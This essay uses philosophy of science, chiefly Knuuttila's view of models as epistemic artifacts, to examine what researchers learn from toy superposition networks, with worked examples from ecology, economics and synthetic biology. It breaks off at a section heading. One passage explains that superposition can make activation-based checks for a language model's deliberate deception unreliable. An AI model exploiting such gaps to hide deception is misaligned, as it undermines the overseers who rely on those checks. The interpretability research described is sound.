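# Models as epistemic artifacts and what researchers learn by manipulating toy neural networks

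## The question, and the terms needed to follow it

Scientists often learn about one thing by studying another. Engineers put a small wooden car in a wind tunnel to find out how air flows around a real one. Ecologists use the Lotka–Volterra model, a pair of equations describing an imaginary population of predators and prey, to think about real animals. The wooden car and the equations are models. A model's target is the real system that people use it to learn about. How people learn about a target from a model is an open question in the philosophy of science, and it is hardest to answer for models that look little like their targets.

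Some of the networks that machine-learning researchers build belong to this awkward group. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network with 20 inputs and 5 hidden dimensions on random numbers rather than text or images. Its only task was to compress each list of 20 numbers into 5 and then recover the original 20. The network has no practical application, and its designers, at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard, did not copy it from any system in use. They nevertheless reported learning something about neural networks from it, and they expected some of their findings to hold for much larger networks.

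In machine learning, "model" means any trained network, including a large language model. Philosophers would instead call the 20-input network the model and the large language model its target.

### Two answers

The traditional answer is that people learn from a model because it represents its target. Knuuttila (2011), in *Modelling and representing*, finds that philosophers of science generally agree on this but disagree widely about what representation is. In the strictest version, the parts of the model correspond one-to-one with the parts of the target, and the relations between them are the same. Ronald Giere, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation*, required only similarity in specified respects and degrees. Other philosophers argue that nothing represents anything until somebody uses it to do so. In all these versions, the 20-input network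 represents large networks, and its lessons apply to them insofar as it depicts them accurately in the respects that matter. Elhage and colleagues use similar language when they call their networks "useful proxies" for studying something they suspect happens in real ones.

Nobody could check in advance whether the small network resembled a language model in the relevant respect. The two plainly share some features, such as multiplying numbers by weights, and plainly differ in others. The researchers wanted to find out whether both pack information in the same way, so they could not start by assuming that the small network was accurate on that point. Knuuttila complains more generally that scientists can usually only tentatively infer any similarity between a model and the world. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, Roman Frigg and Stephan Hartmann describe toy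 models as extremely simplified and strongly distorted renderings of their targets, and they report doubts about whether such models represent at all. Otávio Bueno and Steven French defend the traditional answer, arguing that without some match of structure or some similarity, the successful use of models "would be nothing short of a miracle". They may be right, but they start from the success of models, and whether the 20-input network succeeds with its target is the point in dispute.

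Knuuttila's artifactual account starts from how a model is made. It treats models as objects built for a purpose, which people learn from by constructing and manipulating them. Knuuttila (2021), in *Epistemic artifacts and the modal dimension of modeling*, calls a model an erotetic device (from the Greek for questioning), meaning an artificial system of dependencies that scientists constrain so that it can answer a particular question. For the toy network, the question was whether, and when, a network can store more items than it has room for. The designers defined the items, varied how common they were, retrained the network and looked at what had changed. This taught them how one thing depends on another inside the network, and on Knuuttila's account they did not need an accurate picture of a language model to learn it. She grants that many models do depict their targets successfully, but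 she treats the match as an accomplishment that needs its own justification, whereas on the traditional view the match is what justifies the results.

### Inside a small network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another, mostly by multiplying and adding. Each multiplier is called a weight and sets how strongly one part of the network affects the next. In the 20-input network, the weights combine the 20 inputs into 5 sums. Each sum is the value of one hidden dimension, called hidden because it is neither an input nor an output. A hidden dimension's value for a given input is its activation. The network then applies the same weights in the opposite direction to get from 5 numbers back to 20, and adds a constant, called a bias, to each of the 20. Finally, it applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The network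 has 100 weights and 20 biases, while large language models have billions of weights spread over many layers.

Training sets the weights automatically. It starts from arbitrary weights and runs examples through the network. A formula called the training loss measures how far each output is from the right answer, and training repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. For the 20-input network, the right answer is the input itself. The loss adds up the squared differences between input and output, with a heavier penalty for items the designers marked as important. The designers choose the network's size, the data and the loss, but they have to inspect the trained network to find out its weights, so it can surprise them even though they built it from scratch.

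The items in the list are features. In general, a feature is a property of the input that a network may encode, such as a curve in a photograph or a mention of a particular person in a text. A more precise definition has proved hard to find, and Elhage and colleagues consider three. The first counts any function of the input, which admits arbitrary mixtures like cat-plus-car. The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes any that a network might discover before people do. They prefer the third, which counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to it, though they admit that this is slightly circular.

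The difficulty disappears in the 20-input network because its designers decided that each input coordinate is a feature. This is convenient, but it is also one of the largest differences between the small network and a language model, for which nobody has a list of the true features to check against.

A feature is sparse if it is usually absent. Most positions in a photograph contain no dog's head, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. In the small networks, sparsity (S) is the probability that a feature is zero on a given input. The density, p = 1 − S, is the probability that the feature is active. An active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1.

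### Two features on one line

Suppose a network has two features but only one hidden dimension, so it must store everything on a single line. It could use the line for one feature and drop the other, or it could store the first feature as a distance to the right of zero and the second as a distance to the left, with weights of 1 and −1.

If the first feature has the value 0.7 and the second is absent, the hidden activation is 0.7. Reading it back gives 0.7 for the first feature and −0.7 for the second, and ReLU turns the −0.7 into the correct answer, zero. When only the second feature is active, the signs are reversed and the network again returns the correct values. It makes errors only when both features are active at once. With values of 0.7 and 0.4, the activation is 0.3, and the network returns 0.3 and 0. If both values are 1, they cancel, and the network returns two zeros.

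How much this matters depends on density. Suppose the features are independent and equally important, and the biases are zero. Dropping the second feature adds an average squared error of 1/3 whenever that feature is active, which happens with probability p. Sharing the line also adds 1/3 on average, but only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². Each output then misses by the smaller of the two values. The overall average errors are therefore p/3 for dropping and p²/3 for sharing. When each feature is active on one input in ten, sharing produces a tenth of the error that dropping does; when both features are always active, the errors are equal. Sharing depends on ReLU. Without it, the −0.7 would stay in the output as an error, and Elhage and colleagues explain that a purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

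This arrangement is the smallest case of superposition, which means storing more features than dimensions by giving them directions that are not all at right angles. Features at right angles do not interfere with each other, but a space of 5 dimensions has room for only 5 such directions. The number of directions that can fit almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but features stored this way interfere, so one active feature looks a little like several others.

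Superposition is easy to confuse with polysemanticity. A neuron here is a single hidden unit with its own activation function, such as ReLU. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve, while polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated features. Researchers observe polysemantic neurons directly and propose superposition as an explanation. The explanation is natural because a layer that stores more features than it has neurons cannot give every feature its own neuron. But as Elhage and colleagues point out, a network could also spread a small number of features across all of its neurons, which would make every neuron polysemantic without any superposition.

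### Why the answer matters in practice

Interpretability researchers examine a language model's internals to work out what it is computing, partly for safety. Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive people, and in 2022 the most promising route they saw was to list all of the model's features. If every feature had its own neuron, a list of neurons would be enough. Under superposition it isn't, because features share neurons. Superposition also makes simpler checks unreliable, such as comparing a model's current activations with those from known examples of deception, because the directions for unrelated features overlap and can produce a false match.

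In 2022, Elhage and colleagues traced the idea to earlier work on word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) and on neurons in vision networks. They added small networks in which researchers knew the features beforehand and could see the packing in the weights. The paper discussed several remedies, including training networks that avoid superposition and searching an ordinary network's activations for a larger set of directions, one for each feature. Sparse autoencoders, which take the search approach, are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set.

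People who use such tools on language models are betting that large networks store features roughly as small ones do. If a large network mixes features for some other reason, a tool built to undo superposition could return directions that look tidy but correspond to nothing the network uses. The authors thought that all of their remedies were feasible for toy networks, at least if a loss of performance was acceptable, but that they began to look very difficult for serious ones.

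### Three questions for each case

A finding from a small network can support very different claims. Much of the confusion goes away if we ask, in each case, what the researchers learned about the artifact (the small network itself), what they claimed about another system, and what justified inferring the second from the first.

R.I.G. Hughes made a similar distinction in 1997, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. He separated denotation (the model stands in for a target), demonstration (researchers work out a result within the model) and interpretation (they read that result as a claim about the target). Learning about the artifact is what Hughes calls demonstration, and the claim about another system is what he calls interpretation. Whether an interpretation is warranted is a separate question, since a clear interpretation can still be false.

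Knuuttila might object to separating the artifact from its target in this way. Uskali Mäki distinguishes surrogate systems, which scientists study to learn about the outside world, from substitute systems, which they study without concern for any connection to it. Knuuttila thinks this distinction is too clean for actual practice, because the question that motivates a model's construction already connects the model to the world. She seems right about models, but a claim about 100 weights still needs different evidence from a claim about a language model, even when the same people make both for the same reason.

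The 20-input network is a more complicated case than the wooden car because it is itself a neural network, if a tiny one, and so belongs to the same broad class as its target. Elhage and colleagues rely on this when they write that neural networks show the properties they found "in at least some regimes", though they add that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The first claim needs no outside target, since one instance is enough to show that neural networks can have these properties. It doesn't establish how common the properties are, or whether they occur in a system trained on text.

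To extend their results to language models, the authors relied mainly on agreement with earlier observations of larger networks. For example, InceptionV1, an image classifier, has a greater share of polysemantic neurons in its later layers. Features there are plausibly rarer, and in the small networks rarer features lead to more superposition. This agreement is some evidence, but any other mechanism that mixes more features into later neurons would fit the same observation.

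## Knuuttila's account of models as artifacts

Philosophers who hold that models give knowledge by representing their targets need to explain what representation is. Knuuttila sorts their answers into two groups and thinks both fail. Some philosophers require such a close match between model and target that most working models would not count as representations. Others require so little that calling a model a representation doesn't explain why anyone learns from it.

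### Too strict or too thin

The strict accounts explain representation by shared structure, usually isomorphism, which is a one-to-one match of parts and relations. A good underground map is nearly isomorphic to its railway, because every dot pairs with a station and two dots are neighbours on a line exactly when trains run directly between their stations. If representation is isomorphism, people can learn from representations because any structure they find in the map must also be in the railway.

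If representation were isomorphism, a railway would represent its map as much as the map represents the railway, because isomorphism is symmetric. A map with one station missing wouldn't represent the railway at all, even inaccurately, because the match would no longer be exact. Structure also doesn't determine what a thing represents. Knuuttila mentions the symbols left behind by an extinct civilisation, which stand for nothing until somebody knows how to interpret them. Idealised models are a further problem because they don't match their targets exactly. The Lotka–Volterra equations, for example, allow a population of 40.7 foxes, whereas real foxes come in whole numbers. Defenders of shared structure have replied by requiring only a looser match, or by adding a condition that specifies which thing represents which. Knuuttila doubts that most of them have tried to state the necessary and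 sufficient conditions for representation.

The pragmatic accounts, such as those of Giere and the philosopher Mauricio Suárez, make representation depend on the people who use a model. This deals with the problems above, because the user's intention settles which thing stands for which, and since users make mistakes, a model can represent its target badly. But if a model represents a target because scientists use it that way, then "it gives knowledge because it represents the target" means little more than "it gives knowledge because scientists use it to think about the target". Suárez adds that a model's parts must let a competent user draw conclusions about the target, but he deliberately names no deeper relation that would make those conclusions correct. Knuuttila quotes him and Francesca Pero saying that they do not require such an explanation.

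Some pragmatists bring similarity back as a test of whether a representation succeeds. Knuuttila replies that the users still choose which similarities matter, so the test is not independent of them. She also thinks it is easy to slide from claiming that a model's results fit the data to claiming that the inside of the model resembles the inside of the real system. Scientists can often check the first claim, but the second is much stronger, and the data alone seldom justify it.

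### Looking beyond the model and its target

Both groups examine one model and one target and ask what connects them. Knuuttila thinks this unit of analysis is too small because it leaves out how people built the model, which tools they used, and the other models, experiments and theories they compared it with. She proposes studying all of these together. She takes the emphasis on learning through building and manipulating models from Margaret Morrison and Mary Morgan's 1999 work, and adds that a model needs some tangible form before people can work on it.

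She had reached this idea through an unusual example. In *A parser as an epistemic artifact*, Knuuttila and Voutilainen (2003) discussed a parser, a computer program that analyses the grammar of sentences, as one of many things that scientists call models but that fit poorly with the view of models as abstract structures. They argued that nobody can understand a model apart from the human activity it belongs to, that it must exist in a material form several people can share, and that it can itself become an object of study. In *Models, Representation, and Mediation*, Knuuttila (2005) argued more generally that emphasizing representation restricts our view of models too much, because one model can serve several purposes and has no fixed tie to any target. Sartori (2026) quotes the slogan of that paper, "without materiality, mediation is empty", in *Representation and Artefactualism*, which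 defends the representational view while taking her criticisms seriously.

### Five characteristics

In 2011, Knuuttila listed five connected characteristics that help people to learn from models. The Lotka–Volterra model illustrates most of them.

She starts with constrained design, by which she means that modellers leave things out on purpose so that they can answer a particular question. Ecologists in the 1920s often blamed swings in animal populations on changes in the environment. The mathematician Vito Volterra wanted to know whether a predator and its prey could produce such swings on their own. According to Knuuttila (2020), in *Models, Fictions and Artifacts*, he had no interest in depicting any particular pair of species realistically. He set up an imaginary system that contained only what he called "the voracity and fertility of the co-existing species". With x for the number of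 prey and y for the number of predators, its equations are:

dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = exy − cy

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change. Without the other species, the prey multiply at rate a and the predators die off at rate c. The terms containing xy represent meetings between the species, which kill prey and let the predators breed. When prey are plentiful, the predators multiply and reduce the number of prey. The predators then starve, and the prey recover. Nothing outside the two species drives this cycle, so for this imaginary system the answer to Volterra's question is yes.

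Modellers often treat such simplifications as defects that they will repair later. Other philosophers see them as a way to isolate a real cause, much as an experimenter does in a laboratory. Knuuttila accepts part of this view but finds it too optimistic, because it assumes that modellers already know which causes matter and can tell which of their assumptions is responsible for a result. Often the result depends on the model as a whole. In Volterra's equations, for example, the endless cycles die away if we make the more realistic assumption that the prey have a limited food supply.

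She calls the next characteristic the non-transparency of the representational means, by which she means that the materials and notations people use to build a model add properties of their own. Galileo observed that large ships may break under their own weight when out of the water. A small wooden copy would not show this weakness. At one-tenth scale, it has a thousandth of the weight, but its timbers have a hundredth of the cross-section, so it is ten times stronger for its weight. Notation has similar effects. The populations in Volterra's model change smoothly because he used differential calculus, not because he had found that fish populations change that way. When Michael Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman rebuilt his model as a simulation of separate individuals, they could study local encounters that the original equations cannot describe, but they lost some of the original's simplicity.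 ReLU likewise adds properties of its own to the small network that stores two features on one line.

The third characteristic Knuuttila describes is an orientation towards results. Modellers often begin with the output they want and look for something that will produce it. They save time by borrowing what the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls computational templates, which are equations or methods that people know how to solve and can use in different sciences. Physicists developed the Ising model to study magnets, and others have since applied it to gases and to social and economic systems. Somebody who sees two quantities rising and falling in turn might try the Lotka–Volterra equations before knowing anything about the mechanism. Knuuttila admits that this approach is partly opportunistic. A template that reproduces the pattern is only a starting point, and modellers then adjust it to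 the new subject. They also hope for results that they did not plan.

People can find such results because models are concrete things they can manipulate. Knuuttila borrows an example from the historian Ursula Klein, who describes the chemical formulas that Jacob Berzelius introduced in the nineteenth century as "paper tools." Chemists could try out different accounts of how substances combine by rearranging letters and numbers on paper, as long as the totals still added up.

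Volterra's equations can be manipulated in the same way. Suppose a poison kills both species at the same rate h. The prey's growth rate falls from a to a − h, and the predators' death rate rises from c to c + h. Over a full cycle, the number of predators returns to its starting value, which is possible only if the average number of prey is c/e without the poison and (c + h)/e with it. By the same reasoning, the average number of predators falls from a/b to (a − h)/b. The poison therefore leaves more prey on average, even though it kills them. Sartori cites this result, which biologists call the Volterra property, as one of the useful predictions the model suggests about real populations. It's also a good example of learning by manipulation, since few people would guess it from reading the equations.

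The last characteristic is distributed justification. Knuuttila means that the reasons for believing a model's results come from several sources, including what people built into the model and how it compares with other models, experiments and observations. Volterra's equations began with some support, because predators do eat prey and calculus was a well-understood tool. To claim that the equations explain the catches of a real fishery, someone would also need records of the catches and some way of ruling out the weather as the cause.

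### The later version

Knuuttila sharpened several of these ideas in *Imagination extended and embedded* (2017), which argued against philosophers who compare models to fiction. On the view she criticised, a mathematical model is an imagined object and the equations merely describe it, as a novel describes a detective. She objected that scientists cannot inspect each other's imaginings. They share, check and change equations, diagrams and programs, so she concluded that these must be part of the model. She also described models as erotetic devices, meaning tools for answering questions, and added that a successful model raises new ones.

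Her 2021 paper reduces the account to two main supports, constrained construction and the tools of representation. To analyse the tools, Knuuttila distinguishes mode from medium. The mode is a system of symbols, such as equations, diagrams or a natural language. The medium is the material that carries it, such as ink, a digital computer or living cells. The medium hardly matters for a page of equations, because chalk works as well as ink. It matters much more for the Phillips–Newlyn machine, a model of a national economy in which coloured water flows through tanks and channels. Its users learn about flows of money by watching the water pool and drain.

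She also separates internal from external representation, which lets her reject the traditional view without claiming that models have no meaning. Her example is a road sign that warns of a dangerous turn. Anyone who knows traffic signs can read it, even in a warehouse, and this is internal representation. When the sign is put up beside a road, it also represents a particular turn, which is external representation. Similarly, water represents money within the Phillips–Newlyn machine, whether or not the machine matches any country's economy. The features of the 20-input network are internal representations too, and whether anything in a language model corresponds to them is a question about external representation.

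Knuuttila borrows a related distinction from Weisberg, between dynamical and representational fidelity. A model has dynamical fidelity if its output matches the phenomenon being studied, and representational fidelity if its inner workings match the causes of that phenomenon in the real system. A model can have one without the other. A quartz clock can show the same time as a pendulum clock, but its mechanism would mislead anyone trying to learn how a pendulum clock works. Knuuttila argues that many modellers aim only for dynamical fidelity and can still learn something valuable. Her best example comes from economics.

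### Tobin's imaginary economy

In the 1950s and 1960s, Milton Friedman and other monetarists challenged the prevailing Keynesian economics. Friedman held that inflation is "always and everywhere a monetary phenomenon", and that changes in the quantity of money were the main cause of changes in money income, meaning income in current prices. His most important evidence was that, over the business cycle, both the stock of money and its rate of growth tended to turn before money income did. This seemed to show that changes in money caused changes in income.

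Critics replied that one thing can come before another without causing it. Knuuttila recounts that James Tobin took a different approach in a 1970 paper. He accepted Friedman's findings about timing and built two small model economies to test whether an entirely different mechanism could have produced them. In the first, which he called Friedmanian, the monetary authorities set the money supply independently. In the second, which he called ultra-Keynesian, investment and government spending determine income, and the money supply passively adjusts to the needs of trade. He kept this second economy very simple, with prices that never change, for example, and investors who ignore the interest rate. Yet it reproduced Friedman's timing, with money turning before income even though money had no causal role.

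This sounds paradoxical, but a sketch far simpler than Tobin's model shows how it can happen. Suppose that spending drives income up and down around its trend in a regular cycle of 48 months. Firms borrow from banks to pay for current production, and borrow extra while production is growing, and the banks create money by lending. If Y is income relative to its trend and Y′ is its change per month, we might write the quantity of money, also relative to trend, as

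M = k(Y + 4Y′)

where k is a positive constant. Because borrowing is heaviest while income is still climbing, M reaches its peak nearly four months before Y does. In a regular cycle, the growth rate of anything peaks a quarter of a cycle before the thing itself, which adds another 12 months. An observer would therefore see the growth of money turn down nearly 16 months before income, then the stock of money turn down, and only then income. The observer might well conclude that money was in charge. But M appears nowhere in the account of what drives Y, and if we deleted the equation for money, income would follow exactly the same path.

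Even if there were no extra borrowing and money simply tracked income, the growth rate of money would still turn 12 months early. Some of Friedman's critics suspected that his timing sequences were a mathematical artifact, and this is one way they could have been.

Friedman inferred cause from timing, and Tobin offered a counterexample by describing an economy in which the timing holds but the cause is missing. Such a counterexample doesn't have to resemble any actual economy, and Tobin said he did not believe any economy worked like his ultra-Keynesian one. So Knuuttila seems right that the model's value does not come from its accuracy, although the timing it reproduced was found in real data.

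Tobin showed that timing alone cannot establish that money is the principal cause of changes in income. His model does not show that Friedman's conclusion was false, or that money has no effect on income in any real country. Someone with other reasons to reject the ultra-Keynesian economy could still count the timing evidence in Friedman's favour.

Critics had already warned, without a model, against confusing sequence with cause, but such a general warning is easy to dismiss. A monetarist could have answered that no economic mechanism would produce these particular leads and lags unless money were driving them. Tobin ruled out that answer in 1970 by writing down a mechanism that produced them without money as the driver. When Friedman complained that the model's money demand equation was not genuinely Keynesian, Tobin replied that the equation should be judged as part of the whole model.

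Philosophers call the result a how-possibly claim, meaning a claim that some mechanism could produce a phenomenon, not that it does. Knuuttila distinguishes two kinds of possibility. Something is epistemically possible if scientific knowledge does not rule it out, and objectively possible if the world could really be that way, even if it isn't. She writes that Tobin's model establishes an economic possibility, but also that it remains an open question whether an economy could exist in which the money supply depends entirely on what determines income. These two statements are hard to reconcile. The safer reading is that Tobin established what follows from a set of assumptions, and that whether the assumptions could all hold together in a working economy needs further argument. Economists from Knut Wicksell onwards have supplied some of that argument by developing theories in which the money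 supply responds to the rest of the economy, but nobody can build an ultra-Keynesian economy to test whether it would work.

### A clock made of three genes

Biologists can sometimes build the mechanism they are modeling. Many organisms keep time inside their cells, and since the 1960s researchers have suspected that feedback between genes makes this possible. The idea came from engineering and physics, and nobody knew for certain whether it could work in living cells. In 2000, Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler reported an artificial circuit of three genes, which they called the repressilator.

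Each of the circuit's three genes makes a protein that switches off the next gene, and the third switches off the first. If gene A is active, its protein switches off B, which allows C to become active. C then switches off A, so B becomes active and switches off C, and A becomes active again. A circuit of two such genes could settle with one permanently on and the other off, but with three genes no combination of on and off is stable, so the activity can keep cycling around the ring.

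The researchers began with differential equations for the amounts of the three proteins and the three RNA messages from which the cell makes them. Simulations of these equations suggested that the circuit would oscillate more reliably if the genes were strongly active when on and tightly shut when off. Elowitz and Leibler then assembled the real genes, put them into the bacterium *E. coli*, and attached a fluorescent protein so that they could watch the cycle under a microscope. They did not know most of the biochemical quantities, so the equations could not guarantee that the real circuit would oscillate. Knuuttila quotes Elowitz's later recollection that the first roughly regular pulses were "both reassuring and somewhat surprising".

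The pulses were also noisy, and differed from cell to cell in timing and strength. New simulations that included random fluctuations suggested that chance events inside the cells were responsible. Bacteria are hard to adjust and observe internally, so other researchers built an electronic version in which three voltages represent the three proteins. It kept a steady rhythm despite noise, and Javier Buldú and colleagues got a population of these circuits to oscillate together. But they couldn't explain why the colonies of bacteria had failed to do the same, because they had no good way to translate electrical quantities into biochemical ones.

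All of these versions use the same ring design, but each lets researchers do something the others do not. Researchers could easily change the equations but could not use them to show that the design would work in a cell. The bacteria showed that it would, though they were hard to manipulate. The electronic circuit was easy to manipulate but was not alive. Researchers built these versions to find out whether this kind of feedback could control a living cell. Knuuttila concludes that they did not build any of them to represent a natural circuit, because the three genes do not occur in this arrangement in nature.

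The bacteria are much stronger evidence on this question than Tobin had for his. As Knuuttila points out, the repressilator is made of the same material as natural gene circuits and works under the same constraints inside the cell. When it oscillated, there was an actual cell with such a clock, which settled whether one was possible. The 20-input network has the same advantage because it is itself a neural network. The repressilator's success doesn't show that natural cells keep time with a ring of this kind, or that the same design principles govern natural and engineered systems. Knuuttila says that synthetic biologists are a long way from settling the second point, and she calls the repressilator itself only a partial success.

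### Where the justification comes from

When Knuuttila comes to justification in the 2011 paper, she imagines a reader challenging her attempt to do without accurate representation: "surely at this point it starts to get more difficult?" The challenge is fair, because people can find out what a model does by building and manipulating it, but this doesn't explain why they should believe that anything else does the same. On the traditional view, the results carry over because the model is accurate.

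She grants that this answer is appealing but denies that it explains much, since scientists usually can't examine the target's structure independently to compare it with the model. A good fit between a model's results and the data may also mean less than it seems, because researchers often adjust the model and the data to each other until they agree.

Knuuttila argues that a model's justification is distributed, coming from two sources rather than from accuracy. Researchers build in some of it by using established theory, earlier measurements and mathematical methods that have worked before. The rest comes from what she calls triangulation, checking a model against other models, experiments, observations and background theories that have different weaknesses. The work on the repressilator, which used simulations, bacteria and voltages, is a good example. In the 2021 paper, Knuuttila describes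 triangulation as usually spread over many people, probably very complex and indirect, and usually inconclusive. This fits the repressilator case, since the researchers still could not explain why the bacteria failed to stay in sync.

Knuuttila's strongest argument is to ask what evidence there could be for a model's correctness apart from what has gone into it, the results it gives, and its links to other knowledge. It's hard to think of any. But a representationalist can accept this and add that good evidence of these kinds is evidence that the model is accurate in some respect. Sartori takes roughly this position. He says that when scientists cannot check a target directly, they have to look outside the model, to theories with empirical support and to the results of other models. He and Knuuttila agree about where the evidence comes from but disagree about whether "accurate representation"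 is a helpful name for what it supports.

How much a model's resemblance to a real system matters seems to depend on the claim. Tobin's argument against Friedman works even if the ultra-Keynesian economy resembles no real economy. Resemblance matters more if a biologist says that some natural cell keeps time with a three-gene ring, because this is true only if the cell's own genes repress each other in the way described. Knuuttila says that a model meant to represent an actual system needs representational as well as dynamical fidelity. On her account, however, researchers must establish representational fidelity by other means, and they may learn a good deal from the model before they do.

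### Models that do represent

Knuuttila's account doesn't require her to deny that models can represent, and in 2011 she wrote that it was not directed against representation as such. One of her examples, the San Francisco Bay model, represents its target about as directly as a model can. It covers an acre and a half and reproduces the bay's tides and currents with real water. According to Knuuttila, it showed that a plan to dam the bay would have disastrous effects, and nobody carried out the plan as a result. That demonstration depended on the water in the model behaving like the water in the bay.

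Knuuttila argues that the same model can represent something in some uses and not in others. Scientists sometimes study a model's internal relations and set aside whether it is true of anything. At other times they treat it as a representation of a particular system and derive testable predictions from it.

Knuuttila's (2024) review of the field, *Artifactual Approach to Modeling*, keeps to this position. It appeared in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Scientific Modeling*, which she edited with Natalia Carrillo and Rami Koskinen. In a passage that Sartori quotes, she says that artifactual approaches share a pragmatic attitude and a loosening of the "representational bind", her term for the hold of the traditional view. Sartori finds this a rather general account of how artifactual and representational approaches differ. He thinks several of her objections lose their force against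 a representational view like his, which does not require a model to resemble its target and allows that some models have no target. But he thinks others are serious enough that representationalists should revise their accounts to meet them.

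## Varying sparsity in the 2022 superposition network

By 2022 researchers had suggested superposition as an explanation for polysemantic neurons, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no network in which anyone had unambiguously shown it. They thought they could safely dismiss the idea if no network could store more features than it has dimensions, even noisily. They therefore built small networks that might store features this way and trained them on data of varying sparsity.

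A lot of later work starts from their setup. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes it as the standard theoretical model of superposition. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) calls it a "model organism", biologists' term for a species, such as the fruit fly, that they study to learn about other species.

### The data, the network and the loss

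The designers imagined a much larger network in which every feature has its own neuron, then asked whether a small network could store and recover the larger one's activations. Since the larger network did not exist, they had to invent its activations. They thought real features are sparse, outnumber the available dimensions, and vary in importance, so they gave the invented data these properties.

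Each input x is a list of n independently drawn feature values. Each value is zero with probability S and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the web version of the paper, Elhage and colleagues call the uniform distribution an arbitrary choice and mention two others that would have been just as natural.

The network has a table of weights W, with m rows and n columns, and a list of biases b. It computes

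h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here h is the list of m hidden activations and x′ is the network's reconstruction of x. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden space. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads feature i back by measuring how far h points along Wᵢ. If two columns are not at right angles, each feature leaks into the other's output. Reusing W, instead of adding a separate table for reading features back, makes it clear which direction belongs to which feature.

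Training minimises the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. In the run with n = 20 and m = 5, each feature has 0.7 times the importance of the one before it, so an error on the last feature counts about a thousandth as much as the same error on the first.

After training, the designers measured two quantities for each feature. The first is the length of Wᵢ, which is close to 1 if the network has stored the feature and close to 0 if it has not. For the second, they projected all the other columns onto the direction of Wᵢ and added up the squares. This total is zero if a stored feature shares its direction with no other feature.

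### Raising the sparsity

When every feature was always active, the network stored the five most important features at right angles to one another and dropped the other fifteen. For each dropped feature, the bias supplied the feature's average value, which is the best estimate without any information about that feature.

As S rose, the network began to store extra features in shared directions, starting with the less important features and gradually reaching the most important, until at high sparsity every feature was in superposition. A larger network with 80 features and 20 hidden dimensions gave essentially the same result. A smaller one with five features and two hidden dimensions stored two features with no sparsity, four at 80 per cent sparsity and five at 90 per cent.

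Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear version of the network, without the ReLU. It stored the five most important features at right angles and ignored the rest, regardless of sparsity. Because the two versions differ only in the ReLU, comparing them works like a controlled experiment, and it shows that sparse data alone do not produce superposition in this setup.

To explain the difference, the authors split the loss by how many features are active at once. With 20 features and a density of 0.1, about 70 per cent of non-empty inputs have more than one active feature. At a density of 0.001, only about 1 per cent do. Very sparse data therefore consist almost entirely of empty inputs and inputs with one active feature, and the network's performance depends mostly on those single-feature inputs.

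If feature i is the only active one and has the value 1, output j should be zero, but it receives Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ, where the dot product Wⱼ·Wᵢ measures the overlap between the two directions. The ReLU sets the output to zero whenever this sum is negative. Interference between directions that point away from each other therefore adds nothing to the loss, and a slightly negative bias can also remove small positive interference. The linear network removes neither kind, and its squared loss penalizes negative and positive interference equally.

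### Two features and one dimension

The earlier comparison of two features on one line, with zero biases and equal importance, gave an average error of p/3 for dropping a feature and p²/3 for sharing. We can find out when sharing is worthwhile more generally by setting the importances to 1 and r, with r at most 1.

A network that drops feature 2 can do better than p/3 by using its bias to output a constant guess c. The feature's average value is p/2 and its average square is p/3, so the average squared error is p/3 − pc + c². This is smallest when c = p/2, which leaves p/3 − p²/4. Feature 1 has the dimension to itself and the network recovers it perfectly, so the total cost of dropping feature 2 is

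r(p/3 − p²/4)

For sharing, the biases can stay at zero. Each output accounts for half of the earlier p²/3, and the second half now counts r times as much, so the cost is

(1 + r)p²/6

For equally important features (r = 1), the two costs are as follows.

| Density p | Dropping feature 2 | Sharing the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
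| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Dropping a feature increases the loss less at p = 1 than at p = 0.5 because a feature that is always active is easier to predict.

Setting the two expressions equal shows that sharing wins when

p < 4r/(2 + 5r)

At r = 1 the threshold is 4/7, or about 0.57. If feature 2 is only a tenth as important as feature 1, the threshold falls to 0.16. This is because sharing also adds errors to the more important feature, so it is worthwhile only if those errors are rare.

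Without the ReLU, weights of 1 and −1 make the output for feature 1 equal to x₁ − x₂ plus a bias, so an active feature 2 disturbs it even when feature 1 is absent. The bias can cancel the average disturbance but not the variation around it, which leaves a loss of p/3 − p²/4. The output for feature 2 has the same problem, weighted by r. Sharing therefore gives a total loss of (1 + r)(p/3 − p²/4), while dropping feature 2 still gives r(p/3 − p²/4). Sharing is worse at every density, and the difference equals the loss from dropping a feature of importance 1.

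Choosing other weights doesn't rescue it. For any weights w₁ and w₂ and the best biases, the linear network's loss is p/3 − p²/4 multiplied by

(1 − w₁²)² + r(1 − w₂²)² + (1 + r)w₁²w₂²

This is the two-feature case of a formula that Elhage and colleagues adapted from earlier work on linear networks. The first two terms shrink as the network stores each feature more fully, an effect they call feature benefit, and the last term is interference. With r at most 1, the expression exceeds r by at least (1 − w₁² − rw₂²)², so it can never fall below r, its value when the network drops feature 2. Sharing can therefore do no better than dropping feature 2, though when r = 1, any two weights whose squares add up to 1 do equally well.

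The density appears only in the factor outside this expression, so changing the sparsity scales the linear network's loss without changing the best weights. This is why the linear network with 20 features did not respond to the sweep.

### The phase diagram

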